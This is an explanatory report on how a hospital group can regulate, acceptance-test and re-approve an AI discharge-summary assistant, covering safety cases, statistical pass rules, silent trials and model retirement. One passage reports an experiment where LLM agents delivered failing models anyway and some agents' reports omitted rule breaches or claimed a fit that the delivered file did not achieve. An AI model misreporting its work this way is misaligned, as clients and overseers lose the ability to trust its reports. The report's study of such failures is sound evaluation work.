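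Even software that counts as a medical device may not get an outside check. According to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) AI Scribe Medical Device Qualification Guide*, software for direct diagnosis is in Class IIa and must be assessed by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Other software in this area is in Class I, which the manufacturer certifies itself. The allergy warning could be in either class, depending on whether it counts as "direct diagnosis".

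EU law classifies devices more strictly. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, so a notified body must assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. If the assistant is not a device, it is probably not high-risk, because Annex III of the Act does not list drafting summaries. The intended purpose therefore determines whether the developer faces two sets of heavy duties or almost none.

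That relies heavily on a statement the developer writes itself. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of AI scribes that predates the July guidance, found that UK clinicians lacked support for checking vendors' claims about their products' regulatory status. NHS England has since set up a registry of suppliers, but Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes it as self-certified. A hospital can use the registry to find a supplier's documents but still needs someone to read them.

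### If the hospital's own staff adapt the model

If the group drops the adapting developer and has its own engineers fine-tune an open model, it becomes both provider and deployer under the AI Act. The Act defines a provider to include a body that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. This adds little unless the assistant is high-risk, in which case the group itself has to write the technical documentation, run a quality management system and sign the declaration of conformity.

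In England the group would need both safety cases, because it would be the manufacturer under DCB0129 and the deploying organisation under DCB0160. One officer could approve both, which would remove the main advantage of having two safety cases, that the people who accept the product did not build it. The group should appoint two officers who report to different executives, and ask an outside clinician to review the manufacturer's safety case.

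EU medical device law relaxes some rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses only within its own organisation. Among other conditions, the hospital must be able to explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It normally can't pass the device on to another organisation. If it gave a neighbouring hospital group a copy of an assistant that counted as a device, it could be regulated as an ordinary manufacturer.

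Staff can also take on this role by accident. If the supplier's contract lets the hospital edit the assistant's prompts, a doctor might add "suggest a follow-up dose where appropriate". That line could make the assistant a medical device, and the hospital rather than the supplier would have given it the new purpose. The hospital should let only a few named people change the prompts, and its safety officer should read each change before it takes effect.

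### Four sets of US rules

No single US law does what the AI Act does, and the power to refuse a system varies from one sector to the next.

| | Who prepares the evidence | Who can refuse before use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration, for devices that need its review |
| Language models in banks | Bank, by its own methods | Bank's management |
| High-impact federal uses | Agency, with the vendor's help | Agency official who accepts the risk |
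| Colorado's law of 2026 | Developer and deployer | No outside authority |

For most medical software of moderate risk, the manufacturer must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. New kinds of devices and the riskiest ones need more evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from these rules, including certain tools that advise a clinician who can independently review the basis for the advice. An assistant that links every line of the draft to the entry in the patient's record would have a better claim to this exclusion than one that produces only finished prose. The links would also help the doctor check the draft faster.

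In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for banks on *model risk*, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. It also says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it.

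A bank that uses a traditional statistical model to estimate whether a borrower will repay therefore has official advice on validating it, even if a vendor built it. The guidance doesn't cover a language model used to read the same application, although that model is much harder to validate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out these concerns themselves. Lending and discrimination laws still apply, and the regulators said in April that they would soon ask for views on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank could sensibly apply the guidance's principles to language models anyway, especially the one about validating a vendor's product.

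OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets firmer rules for federal agencies. Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also train the operators, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and give people harmed by a decision a way to appeal. An agency that hadn't put these practices in place was supposed to stop using the system by April 2026.

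The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to OMB, publishes a summary and reconsiders it every year. Small, short pilot projects can also go ahead without the full set of practices.

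Suppose a veterans' hospital wants the discharge assistant during a severe shortage of doctors. Waiving the tests might be defensible if patients would otherwise go home with no summary. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the system, and part of that officer's job is to promote the use of AI. OMB learns of the waiver but doesn't have to approve it. A limit of, say, 90 days would suit an emergency better than a yearly review.

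### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law to divide duties between the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It would have required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes that duty (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

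Colorado's new AI act applies from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The act covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires documentation and disclosure, and gives the people affected certain rights. Deployers no longer have to do yearly impact assessments. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

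The act probably wouldn't cover the assistant, because a discharge summary doesn't decide whether anyone gets treatment. It might well cover a tool that ranked patients for scarce places in a rehabilitation clinic. The hospital would then have to tell patients about a system it understands mainly from the developer's documents.

The act voids any contract term that makes someone else pay for a party's own violations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Even a powerful vendor therefore can't use its standard terms to make the hospital pay for the vendor's failure to document a product, and the hospital can't pass on the cost of its own failures either.

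### Duties that fall between the parties

The client often has to document something that only the vendor knows. In England, a supplier must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case report. But the risk file for a medical device under the international standard ISO 14971 belongs to the manufacturer, and Shahidipour notes that the manufacturer does not have to share it. The manufacturer must disclose only the risks that remain.

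The two NHS standards also don't apply to device software that isn't part of a health IT system. A hospital that buys such a product may therefore get less evidence than it would for ordinary hospital software, although the device is probably riskier. The discharge assistant reads the electronic record, so it is part of a health IT system and the hospital keeps its right to the safety case.

A right to a document doesn't guarantee that the document will be useful. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) complain in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that some suppliers appear to treat safety documents as an afterthought. A developer that adapts an existing model may also lack the original model's training records.

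EU law addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will get. Makers of free, open-source components are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. It is hard to see how this will work for an open model, which thousands of companies may download without contacting the laboratory that trained it. With a closed model, a small developer has little leverage, because the model's maker can decline to sell to it for high-risk uses.

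Another gap opens when each side's safety case relies on the other's work, and more documents would not fix it. The developer may write that serious errors in drafts are acceptable because a doctor checks every one. The hospital may write that a quick check is enough because the developer keeps serious errors below 1%. If 1% of 200,000 summaries a year had a serious error, doctors who caught nine in ten would miss 200, and doctors who caught only half would miss 1,000. Both safety cases could be complete, signed and consistent with each other even if no one had measured how many errors the doctors catch.

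The NHS standards partly deal with this, because the manufacturer must tell the hospital which safety measures it is leaving to the hospital, and the hospital must assess and implement them. For the discharge assistant, that duty should include measuring how well doctors catch errors in its drafts. The hospital could plant known errors in 200 practice drafts and count how many its doctors find on an ordinary working day.

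If a vendor won't disclose something the hospital must document, the hospital can ask the vendor to show the material in confidence to an evaluator, who reports only the conclusion. Sometimes the hospital can run a test instead, for example by measuring how often the assistant leaves out an allergy rather than asking how the model learned to include them. Tests can't replace every document, since they can't show whether the developer had permission to train on the patient records it used. If neither method works, the hospital's safety case should state what is missing, and the executive responsible for accepting the risk should either sign beneath that statement or refuse the system.

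## The client's acceptance test

When the developer delivers the discharge assistant, the hospital group has the developer's test results, a list of known faults and the supplier's safety case. None of these shows how the assistant performs with the group's own patients, records and doctors. The group has to find that out through the acceptance test, and under the order it has eight weeks from delivery to finish the test and decide whether to accept the assistant.

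| When | Step | What the hospital needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before delivery | Freeze the version | Which model, prompts, settings and data connections are on trial? |
| Until delivery | Check the developer's evidence | Did the developer test this version, and what did it count as an error? |
| Weeks 1–4 | Grade drafts from the sealed records | How often do serious errors occur? |
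| Weeks 3–5 | Run on live cases without using the drafts | Does the assistant cope with unfinished records? |
| Weeks 6–7 | Supervised pilot on two wards | Do doctors find the errors that remain? |
| Week 8 | Decide, and record the reasons | Who accepts which risks, and on what evidence? |

Freezing a version means the developer changes nothing that could affect a draft until the hospital has decided. If the developer repairs the pharmacy connection in week four, the drafts from the first three weeks come from a product the hospital will never use, so the doctors have to grade new ones.

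Some clients can't freeze the model or the prompt during the test. The Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* tested a tool from Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software. Epic chose and maintained the model and kept the exact wording of the prompt secret. A hospital in that position can run the same 20 records through the tool on the first and last days of the test and compare the drafts. Models vary a little from run to run, but large differences would suggest that the vendor had changed something.

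Before the doctors start grading, the hospital should also rerun a few of the developer's own test cases on the delivered version. If the results don't match the developer's, someone has tested or delivered the wrong version.

### When a developer's results don't carry over

The best-known warning comes from Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed this conventional statistical model by the time University of Michigan researchers published a test of it in 2021. Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 76–83%, but the researchers measured 63% at Michigan. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would get 50%.

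The raw counts look worse. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%), according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It missed them even though it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that wasn't meaningful to hospitals or patients.

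The developer of a discharge assistant could make the same mistake in good faith. If it counts only the serious errors that ward doctors corrected, its figure leaves out the ones they overlooked, which are the ones that reach patients.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that fixed several of the faults and that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 82% to 92%, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's alert setting could miss many more cases or get far more false alarms.

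Language models also perform unevenly from site to site and task to task. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* used records from two US medical centres to predict which emergency patients would return and need admission. The language model beat the best conventional method at one centre, but at the other a simple statistical model matched it for much less money, apparently because that centre's coded data were already informative.

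In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on Lausanne University Hospital's own French records. The best models almost always found two sentences about a purple dinosaur hidden in discharge letters, but none of the six summarised discharge letters well. One model with extra medical training translated worse than the general model it came from, and clinicians found invented content in 55% of its translations. These were small models chosen to run on the hospital's modest hardware, and much better ones are now available. Even so, a hospital that had relied only on the hidden-sentence test, or on the word "medical" in a model's description, would have chosen badly.

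Of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% evaluate their accuracy locally and only 44% look for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*.

### How many drafts to grade

Under the hospital's order, at most 1% of the drafts in the test may contain a serious error, so in a test of 500 drafts the assistant passes with up to five. Passing doesn't establish that its long-run rate of serious errors is below 1%. An assistant with a rate of 1% would pass 62% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 7% of the time.

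To show that the long-run rate is below 1%, the hospital needs a stricter rule. The simplest is to allow no serious errors. An assistant with a 1% rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of producing *n* drafts without a serious error, and this chance first falls below 5% at 299 drafts. If the assistant makes no serious errors in 299 drafts, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, meaning that an assistant at or above the limit would have passed less than 5% of the time.

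But most good assistants would fail this test too. An assistant that makes serious errors in 0.5% of drafts, half the limit, would pass with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. To be 95% sure of passing, the developer would need an assistant that makes about one serious error in 5,800 drafts. If the rule allows one error, the hospital needs 473 drafts to be as confident that the error rate is below the limit, and the 0.5% assistant's chance of passing rises only to about 32%.

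| Drafts | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% | Grading hours for each of two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 50 |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 5% | 0.1% | 79 |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | 5% | Almost none | 324 |
| 500 (the order's rule) | 5 | 96% | 62% | 7% | 83 |

The hospital could accept a bad assistant or reject a good one. Rejecting a good one hurts both the developer and the hospital, whose doctors would go on writing every summary themselves. For a given number of drafts, changing the acceptance rule to reduce one risk increases the other, so reducing both requires a larger test. The group has plenty of records, but doctors' time limits how many drafts can be graded. If each doctor grades for four hours a week and spends ten minutes on each draft, grading 500 drafts twice in four weeks takes about 11 doctors.

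For errors that could seriously injure someone, allowing five in 500 drafts seems too lenient. Allowing none in 299 is hard on the developer, who would probably raise the price to cover the risk. The third design is fairest to both but takes the most work. The group should have settled this before signing, because it now needs the developer's agreement to tighten the rule. If the developer refuses, the group can accept under the existing rule and have doctors grade another 100 drafts a week for the first 15 weeks of use, bringing the total to 2,000, about the size of the third design.

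All these figures hold only if the test records come from a random sample of the patients the assistant will serve. A sample taken on weekdays in June is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform on a Saturday night in January. Even a random sample gives imprecise error rates for small groups. If a tenth of patients take blood thinners, 500 drafts include only about 50 for them, and finding no serious errors in those 50 shows only that the rate in that group is probably below 6%.

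### Graders who disagree and tests that repeat

Grading mistakes can decide the result when the rule allows few errors. If one doctor graded 299 drafts alone, wrongly found a serious error in one of every 100 sound drafts, and the rule allowed no errors, even a flawless assistant would fail 95% of the time. Under the order, two doctors grade each draft and a third decides where they disagree. If all three make such mistakes at the same rate and independently of one another, a flawless assistant fails only about 9% of the time.

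Doctors also miss errors. If each notices four out of five, the three together catch about 90%, so an assistant with a true error rate of 1.1% appears to have a rate of 1%. Doctors who trained in the same department may overlook the same errors, in which case a third opinion helps less.

The measured failure rate also depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between reviewers. In the Dutch study, the rate is 3% if both reviewers must agree that the model failed and 15% if one reviewer's judgment is enough.

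That study also excluded six cases from the sample because the tool had failed to produce a summary. This was reasonable for a study of writing quality, but a hospital should count such failures. Six in 300 is 2%, which would leave about 4,000 of the group's patients a year without a draft.

Grading more drafts after a narrow failure makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the hospital finds one error in 299 drafts and only then extends the test to 473, which it may mistake for applying the second rule in the table. An assistant with a 1% error rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The hospital can test in stages, but it has to fix the stages beforehand and make each one stricter.

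Reusing the same records for the second test is worse, because the developer could fix just the six or so drafts that failed the first. An assistant with a 2% failure rate could then pass, while its rate for new patients stayed close to 2%, or nearly 4,000 drafts a year.

The order avoids this by requiring new records after each correction. It still gives the developer three attempts, so under the no-error rule an assistant that still makes serious errors in 1% of drafts would have a 14% chance of passing at least once. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the hospital would need to require 406 drafts without a serious error on each attempt.

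### Running without acting on the outputs

Grading an assistant on past records can't show how it handles incomplete ones. Last month's record is complete, but on the morning of a discharge the last blood results may be missing and the pharmacist may not have finished. An assistant that summarises complete records well may fill those gaps with guesses.

A *silent trial* tests for this. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials in pathology, defines one as running a frozen system on live clinical data while hiding its outputs from clinicians. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. In the hospital group, the assistant would draft a summary for each discharge while the doctor wrote one as usual. Graders would compare a sample of the pairs, and software would log every failed connection and missing draft.

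Penda, which runs clinics in Kenya, used the method with a language model that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first gave clinicians the tool during an induction period and made its last improvements then, before the main evaluation. During that evaluation, the tool also ran silently for a comparison group, so Penda could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The hospital could do the same with a third ward during its pilot.

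A silent trial can't show how people will use the drafts. To test that, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with careful monitoring and stopping rules set in advance. In the hospital's pilot, doctors on two wards would correct and sign real drafts, and a second doctor would read each signed summary before it left the hospital. The second doctor's error count would be the first direct measurement of what the signing doctors miss. The pilot might stop at once if a signed summary contained a wrong dose. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of the safety nonprofit ECRI urges buyers of AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The hospital should name that person before the pilot starts.

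Stanford University (2026) reports that discharge summaries from an AI tool piloted at its hospital in summer 2025 were safe, and that doctors who used the tool had lower burnout scores. The pilot covered one unit and had no comparison group, so other changes on the ward may explain some of the improvement.

### The Bonn radiology pilot

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) is University Hospital Bonn's unusually full account of how it approved a language model for its staff. The hospital installed the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on a server that could not reach the internet. In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them in training, used it for a week in their daily work. They had ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as translating a report or drafting its conclusion.

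An ethics board approved the study, and five other parties had to agree to the system.

| Party | What it gave or required |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and the formal basis for running the system |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of data flows; deletion of chats within 30 days |
| Information security officer | A live audit and a document on the system's security |
| Works council | No usage statistics for monitoring staff; use stays voluntary |
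| Compliance department | A course on AI before anyone gets access |

None of these conditions sets a required level of accuracy, so a hospital could obtain all five agreements without knowing how often the model is wrong. The parties decided whether the hospital could run the model safely and lawfully, and left the quality of its answers to be assessed in the pilot and by the doctors who used it.

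After the week, the radiologists reported any critical errors, defined as those that could have harmed a patient if uncorrected. Three of the 16 who had used the model to draft conclusions reported at least one, and two of those three reported several. No one reported a critical error in six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when reworking a given text than when writing a new one.

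The pattern is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. Translation got the best ratings, but only two people had tried it. The study also counted the users who noticed an error rather than the drafts that contained one, so the hospital group couldn't compare the results with a 1% limit. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that no independent panel graded the outputs. The results therefore omit errors that the radiologists overlooked.

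The Bonn system now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. The pilot is reasonable evidence that the server is stable and that radiologists find some prompts useful, but it is weak evidence for other departments. Writing a discharge summary is more like writing a radiologist's conclusion, the task with the most reported errors, than like translating.

The works council's condition could also affect the discharge assistant. A hospital might log how long each doctor spends on a draft to learn whether the drafts are being read, but this is close to the monitoring that Bonn's council ruled out. A hospital with a similar council should agree with it before the pilot on what the hospital may measure, perhaps reading times by ward, without names.

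### What a pass certifies

Engineers often buy *system models*, programs that behave like a physical device. The client hands over a description and measurements, the supplier returns a model with a report, and the client checks the model against the measurements. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that tested what a client learns when a model passes this check. AI agents based on 16 language models acted as the suppliers, working on four simulated devices and one real switching magnet.

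One of the simulated devices was a battery-driven motor with a load. An agent delivered a model of it whose error was at most 1.03 times the sensor noise, and the model also matched five further experiments that no agent had seen. But the model created energy, taking in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy over 20 seconds and giving out 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

The fault was in a physical constant that appears in two equations. The agent had fitted it as two separate numbers, and the battery voltage and other values had shifted to compensate, so the curves still matched. Comparing the power going in with the power coming out exposed the error at once, which more measurements of the same kind could not have done. This was the only such case among 68 models that the researchers could check this way, so the study shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

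The hospital can use the same kind of check. In every correct summary, each current drug and dose must match the pharmacy record, and each recorded allergy must appear. Software can check this on all 200,000 summaries a year, while doctors can grade only a few hundred and may miss a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph.

Most failures in the study were simpler. The nine language models that could reach the required accuracy on at least one simulated device had 58 failed runs between them. In 39 of these, the delivered model missed the pass mark even on the data the agent had used to build it. The agents knew how noisy the measurements were, but the task description did not include the pass mark. In 23 of the 39 runs, the agent reported a shortfall but delivered the model anyway.

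Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three of the worst combinations of agent and task with the pass mark written into the task. The agents succeeded in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine under the old wording. The experiment was small and used cases the agents had tended to fail, but it supports including numerical requirements in the order.

The suppliers' reports were a poor substitute for inspecting the product. Six models of the motor matched the measurements but broke a rule about permitted components, and none of their reports mentioned this. Another report listed an excellent fit, but the delivered file still contained the starting values and missed the measurements by 750 times the noise.

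The magnet's builder could not tell two models of it apart by their results. After reading the files, the builder would have adapted one model to a new design and refitted the other. An acceptance test covers only the conditions it includes, so it gives little evidence of how the product will perform under others.

### The decision and who signs it

A good average score should not make up for a serious failure. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI advice in industrial plants. Advice that fails any one of its safety checks gets no overall score, however useful it is otherwise. The paper also warns that passing the benchmark is not the same as acceptance at a particular site, which still requires an accountable person's approval.

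In the hospital's test, the medical director should not be able to accept the assistant if it exceeds the limit on serious errors, even if doctors love its drafts. The medical director still has to weigh everything else before accepting an assistant that stays within the limit.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every limit met, no worrying pattern | 2 serious errors in 500 drafts, with different causes |
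| Accept with conditions | Limits met, but one risk stands out | 4 errors in 500, all for patients on blood thinners; doctors write those summaries themselves until a new version passes |
| Return for correction | A limit missed, with a cause the developer can fix | 9 errors in 500, all from scanned letters |
| Reject | No sign that a correction would help, or no attempts left | 11 errors in 500 on the third attempt, with no common cause |

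Acceptance with conditions is useful but easy to abuse. Each condition needs a date, a person who checks it and a consequence if nobody meets it. Without these, conditional acceptance amounts to full acceptance. The hospital can restrict its own use of the assistant without asking anyone, but the developer has to agree to any condition that gives it more work. The hospital has more influence over the developer before paying, so it could hold back part of the price until the developer has met the condition.

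Under the hospital's order, the hospital can only return the first two rejected deliveries for correction, and it can refuse for good only after the third attempt. If the first delivery is hopeless, both sides may prefer to agree to end the contract early.

The medical director signs the acceptance because they answer for the risk to patients. The clinical safety officer and the security officer should each sign a statement of their own findings, so there is a record of their advice. The manager who ran the project should present the results but not sign the acceptance, because a rejection would look like their own failure.

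*Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the research, also recommends explicit human sign-off where the risk is moderate or high, and separate results for different groups of patients. The record should contain the version number, the pass mark and the date it was set, the list of test records, every grade including the disputed ones, any departure from the plan, and the reasons for the decision. If a patient is injured because of a summary two years later, investigators will want to know what the medical director had seen.

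### Signs of a hollow test

A hospital can follow all these steps and still have a test that no product would fail. Ontario came close to this when it approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for doctors. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a supplier's score and a presence in Ontario for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A supplier that got no marks for accuracy could in principle have scored 96% overall.

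Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which each AI notetaker took notes on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 products had some problem and nine invented information about the patient. Two consultations are far too few to show that a product is good, but a product that invents facts in either one raises serious doubts.

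Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) adds that five suppliers were approved without the required risk or privacy assessments. It also quotes a consultant who objects that the tested products are out of date and newer ones are better. That may be true, but the scoring would have undervalued accuracy however new the products were. A group of doctors who use such tools argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that the bigger fault was relying on suppliers' unchecked claims about themselves.

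The auditor found that nothing required doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes. The minister responsible replied that humans are still part of the process (CP24, 2026).

A test that uses only the vendor's cases also has little value. The hospital may include some of those cases to confirm the developer's results, but they shouldn't count towards the limit.

Changing the pass mark after seeing the results is harder to spot, because the change often looks like a correction. Suppose the doctors find six serious errors in 500 drafts, one more than the order allows. Someone then points out that one of the six was a wrong dose of a mild painkiller and should count as moderate. They may be right, but nobody would have looked for a grading mistake if the total had been five, and nobody is looking for moderate errors that should count as serious. The graders should settle the class of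 every error before anyone adds them up. If the definition is wrong, the hospital should correct it and test again on new records.

A launch date fixed before the test puts pressure on everyone involved to accept the assistant. If the hospital's board has announced that the assistant will start on 1 August and the eight-week test ends on 27 July, rejecting it means cancelling training and explaining the delay to the board, while accepting it despite doubts causes no trouble that week. Before grading starts, the medical director should ask the board what happens to the date if the assistant fails. If the date can't move, the hospital should resolve that problem before its doctors spend more than 160 hours grading drafts.

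## After approval: version changes, suspension and liability for harm

Suppose the medical director signs the acceptance on 27 July 2027 and the assistant goes live in August. The signature covers only the model version, configuration and intended use that the doctors tested. If the developer installs a newer model in September, the hospital no longer knows how often the assistant makes serious errors, even if the newer model is better on average.

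### Which changes end an approval

Changing a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, makes it a different model. A replacement may not be closely related to the old model. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to clients who still use GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

A change in configuration can matter as much. The hospital may have tested the assistant with a setting that limits variation in its output between runs. In October 2026 Anthropic removed three such settings, including "temperature", from the new version of its software connection, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A new prompt, tool or data source also changes the drafts. If the assistant starts reading scanned letters, it may find allergies it used to miss, but it may also copy a drug list from 2019.

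An approval can end when the users change, even if the drafts stay the same. The pilot measured how many errors the hospital's own doctors caught, and agency staff may catch fewer. A new purpose, such as using the drafts to prepare bills, raises questions the test didn't cover.

EU law has a narrower test because the test decides who counts as the manufacturer. Under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a modification is *substantial* if product safety rules treat it as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

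Replacing the model might not count as a substantial modification if the developer anticipated the replacement in its risk assessment. The hospital's test results would still be out of date, so it should retest much more often than it would if it waited for a legally substantial modification.

### Four ways to handle new versions

| Arrangement | Advantage for the client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
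| Fixed version with a retirement date | The tested version stays in use | The developer usually sets the date |
| Notice with a right to retest | The client can refuse a version that fails | The notice may be shorter than the test |
| Changes agreed in advance, within limits | Small improvements need no new approval | Someone has to foresee the changes |
| Free updating | Fixes arrive at once | The client may be using a version it never tested |

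OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" always points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI changed that model on 7 October 2026. A hospital whose assistant used chat-latest would have got a different model that day without changing its own software. OpenAI recommends the GPT-6 family for production use.

A client can prevent silent replacement by *pinning* a version, which means naming the exact version in its software, but the developer can still retire that version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, and it may act faster for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. A client that needs six months' notice should therefore include it in its contract.

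Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Once a model is retired, all requests to it fail. The hospital's acceptance test takes eight weeks, or 56 days, so the minimum notice would leave the adapting developer four days to rebuild the assistant on another model. Six months' notice would be enough for four weeks of rebuilding, a full test, six weeks of corrections and a second test.

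Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each model. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 9 November 2027, only 15 weeks after the medical director's signature in the example. The hospital should ask for this date before it signs the order and start testing a replacement well before any notice arrives.

The notice period can also depend on where the developer rents the model. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this for models from providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Short notice does less damage with an open model, because the developer can run it elsewhere.

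Fine-tuned models are especially vulnerable to model retirement. OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they came from, so an assistant fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 would stop working on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, even existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning on OpenAI's self-service platform. The adapting developer would have to switch to prompts and retrieval or fine-tune someone else's model, and the hospital would in effect be testing a new product.

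### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA can authorise changes to a medical device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and install them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

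The discharge assistant is probably not a medical device, but the hospital and the developer could put a similar plan in their contract. The plan might let the developer retrain the assistant on new summaries every quarter, if the intended use stays the same and the new version passes an agreed test. A version that suggested doses would fall outside the plan, however well it did on the test.

This kind of plan works best for changes the adapting developer controls. That developer can say how it will retrain the assistant, but it doesn't know how the original developer's next model will differ from the current one. A plan that permitted "upgrades to the underlying model" would in effect allow any new model unless each upgrade had to pass a full test.

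The plan may also help the developer under EU law, because a change the developer foresaw in its first risk assessment is less likely to count as a substantial modification. Developers therefore have a reason to list every change they can think of, so the hospital should accept only changes that come with a test and a limit.

### A retest rule for the hospital

| Change | Before the hospital uses it |
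|---|---|
| New underlying model, or retraining outside the agreed plan | Full acceptance test |
| New purpose or patient group | New terms in the order and a full test on suitable records |
| New data source or tool | Regression test, plus doctors' grading of 300 drafts that use it |
| New prompt, or retraining within the agreed plan | Regression test |
| New group of users | Supervised pilot with those users |
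| Urgent security fix | Install at once; regression test within two working days |

A *regression test* checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The hospital would run the new version on 300 stored records and compare its drafts with the approved version's. Two doctors would read only the pairs that differ in a clinical fact. If 40 pairs differ, each doctor reads 80 drafts, which takes about 13 hours instead of the 83 hours a full test takes. The new version passes if it makes no serious error that the approved version avoided.

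Passing the regression test shows only that a change probably causes new serious errors in fewer than 1% of drafts, so the test is too weak for a new model. Software can also check the drugs and allergies in 5,000 drafts overnight. If it finds no new mistakes, the rate of new drug and allergy errors is probably below 0.06%, or 120 drafts a year.

Small changes can add up. Suppose each of ten successive updates causes serious errors in another 0.1% of drafts. Comparing each update with the previous version on 300 records would miss the new errors about three times in four. Comparing the tenth update with the last version that passed a full test, also on 300 records, would reveal the added errors, now in 1% of drafts, about 95% of the time. The hospital should keep the fully tested version's drafts for this comparison, because it can't rerun a model after the developer has retired it.

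If the old version is retired before the new one passes, the doctors should go back to writing summaries themselves. An approaching retirement date is no evidence that the replacement is safe. The hospital could avoid the gap by having a second assistant, based on a different model, tested and ready, but it would have to pay for both.

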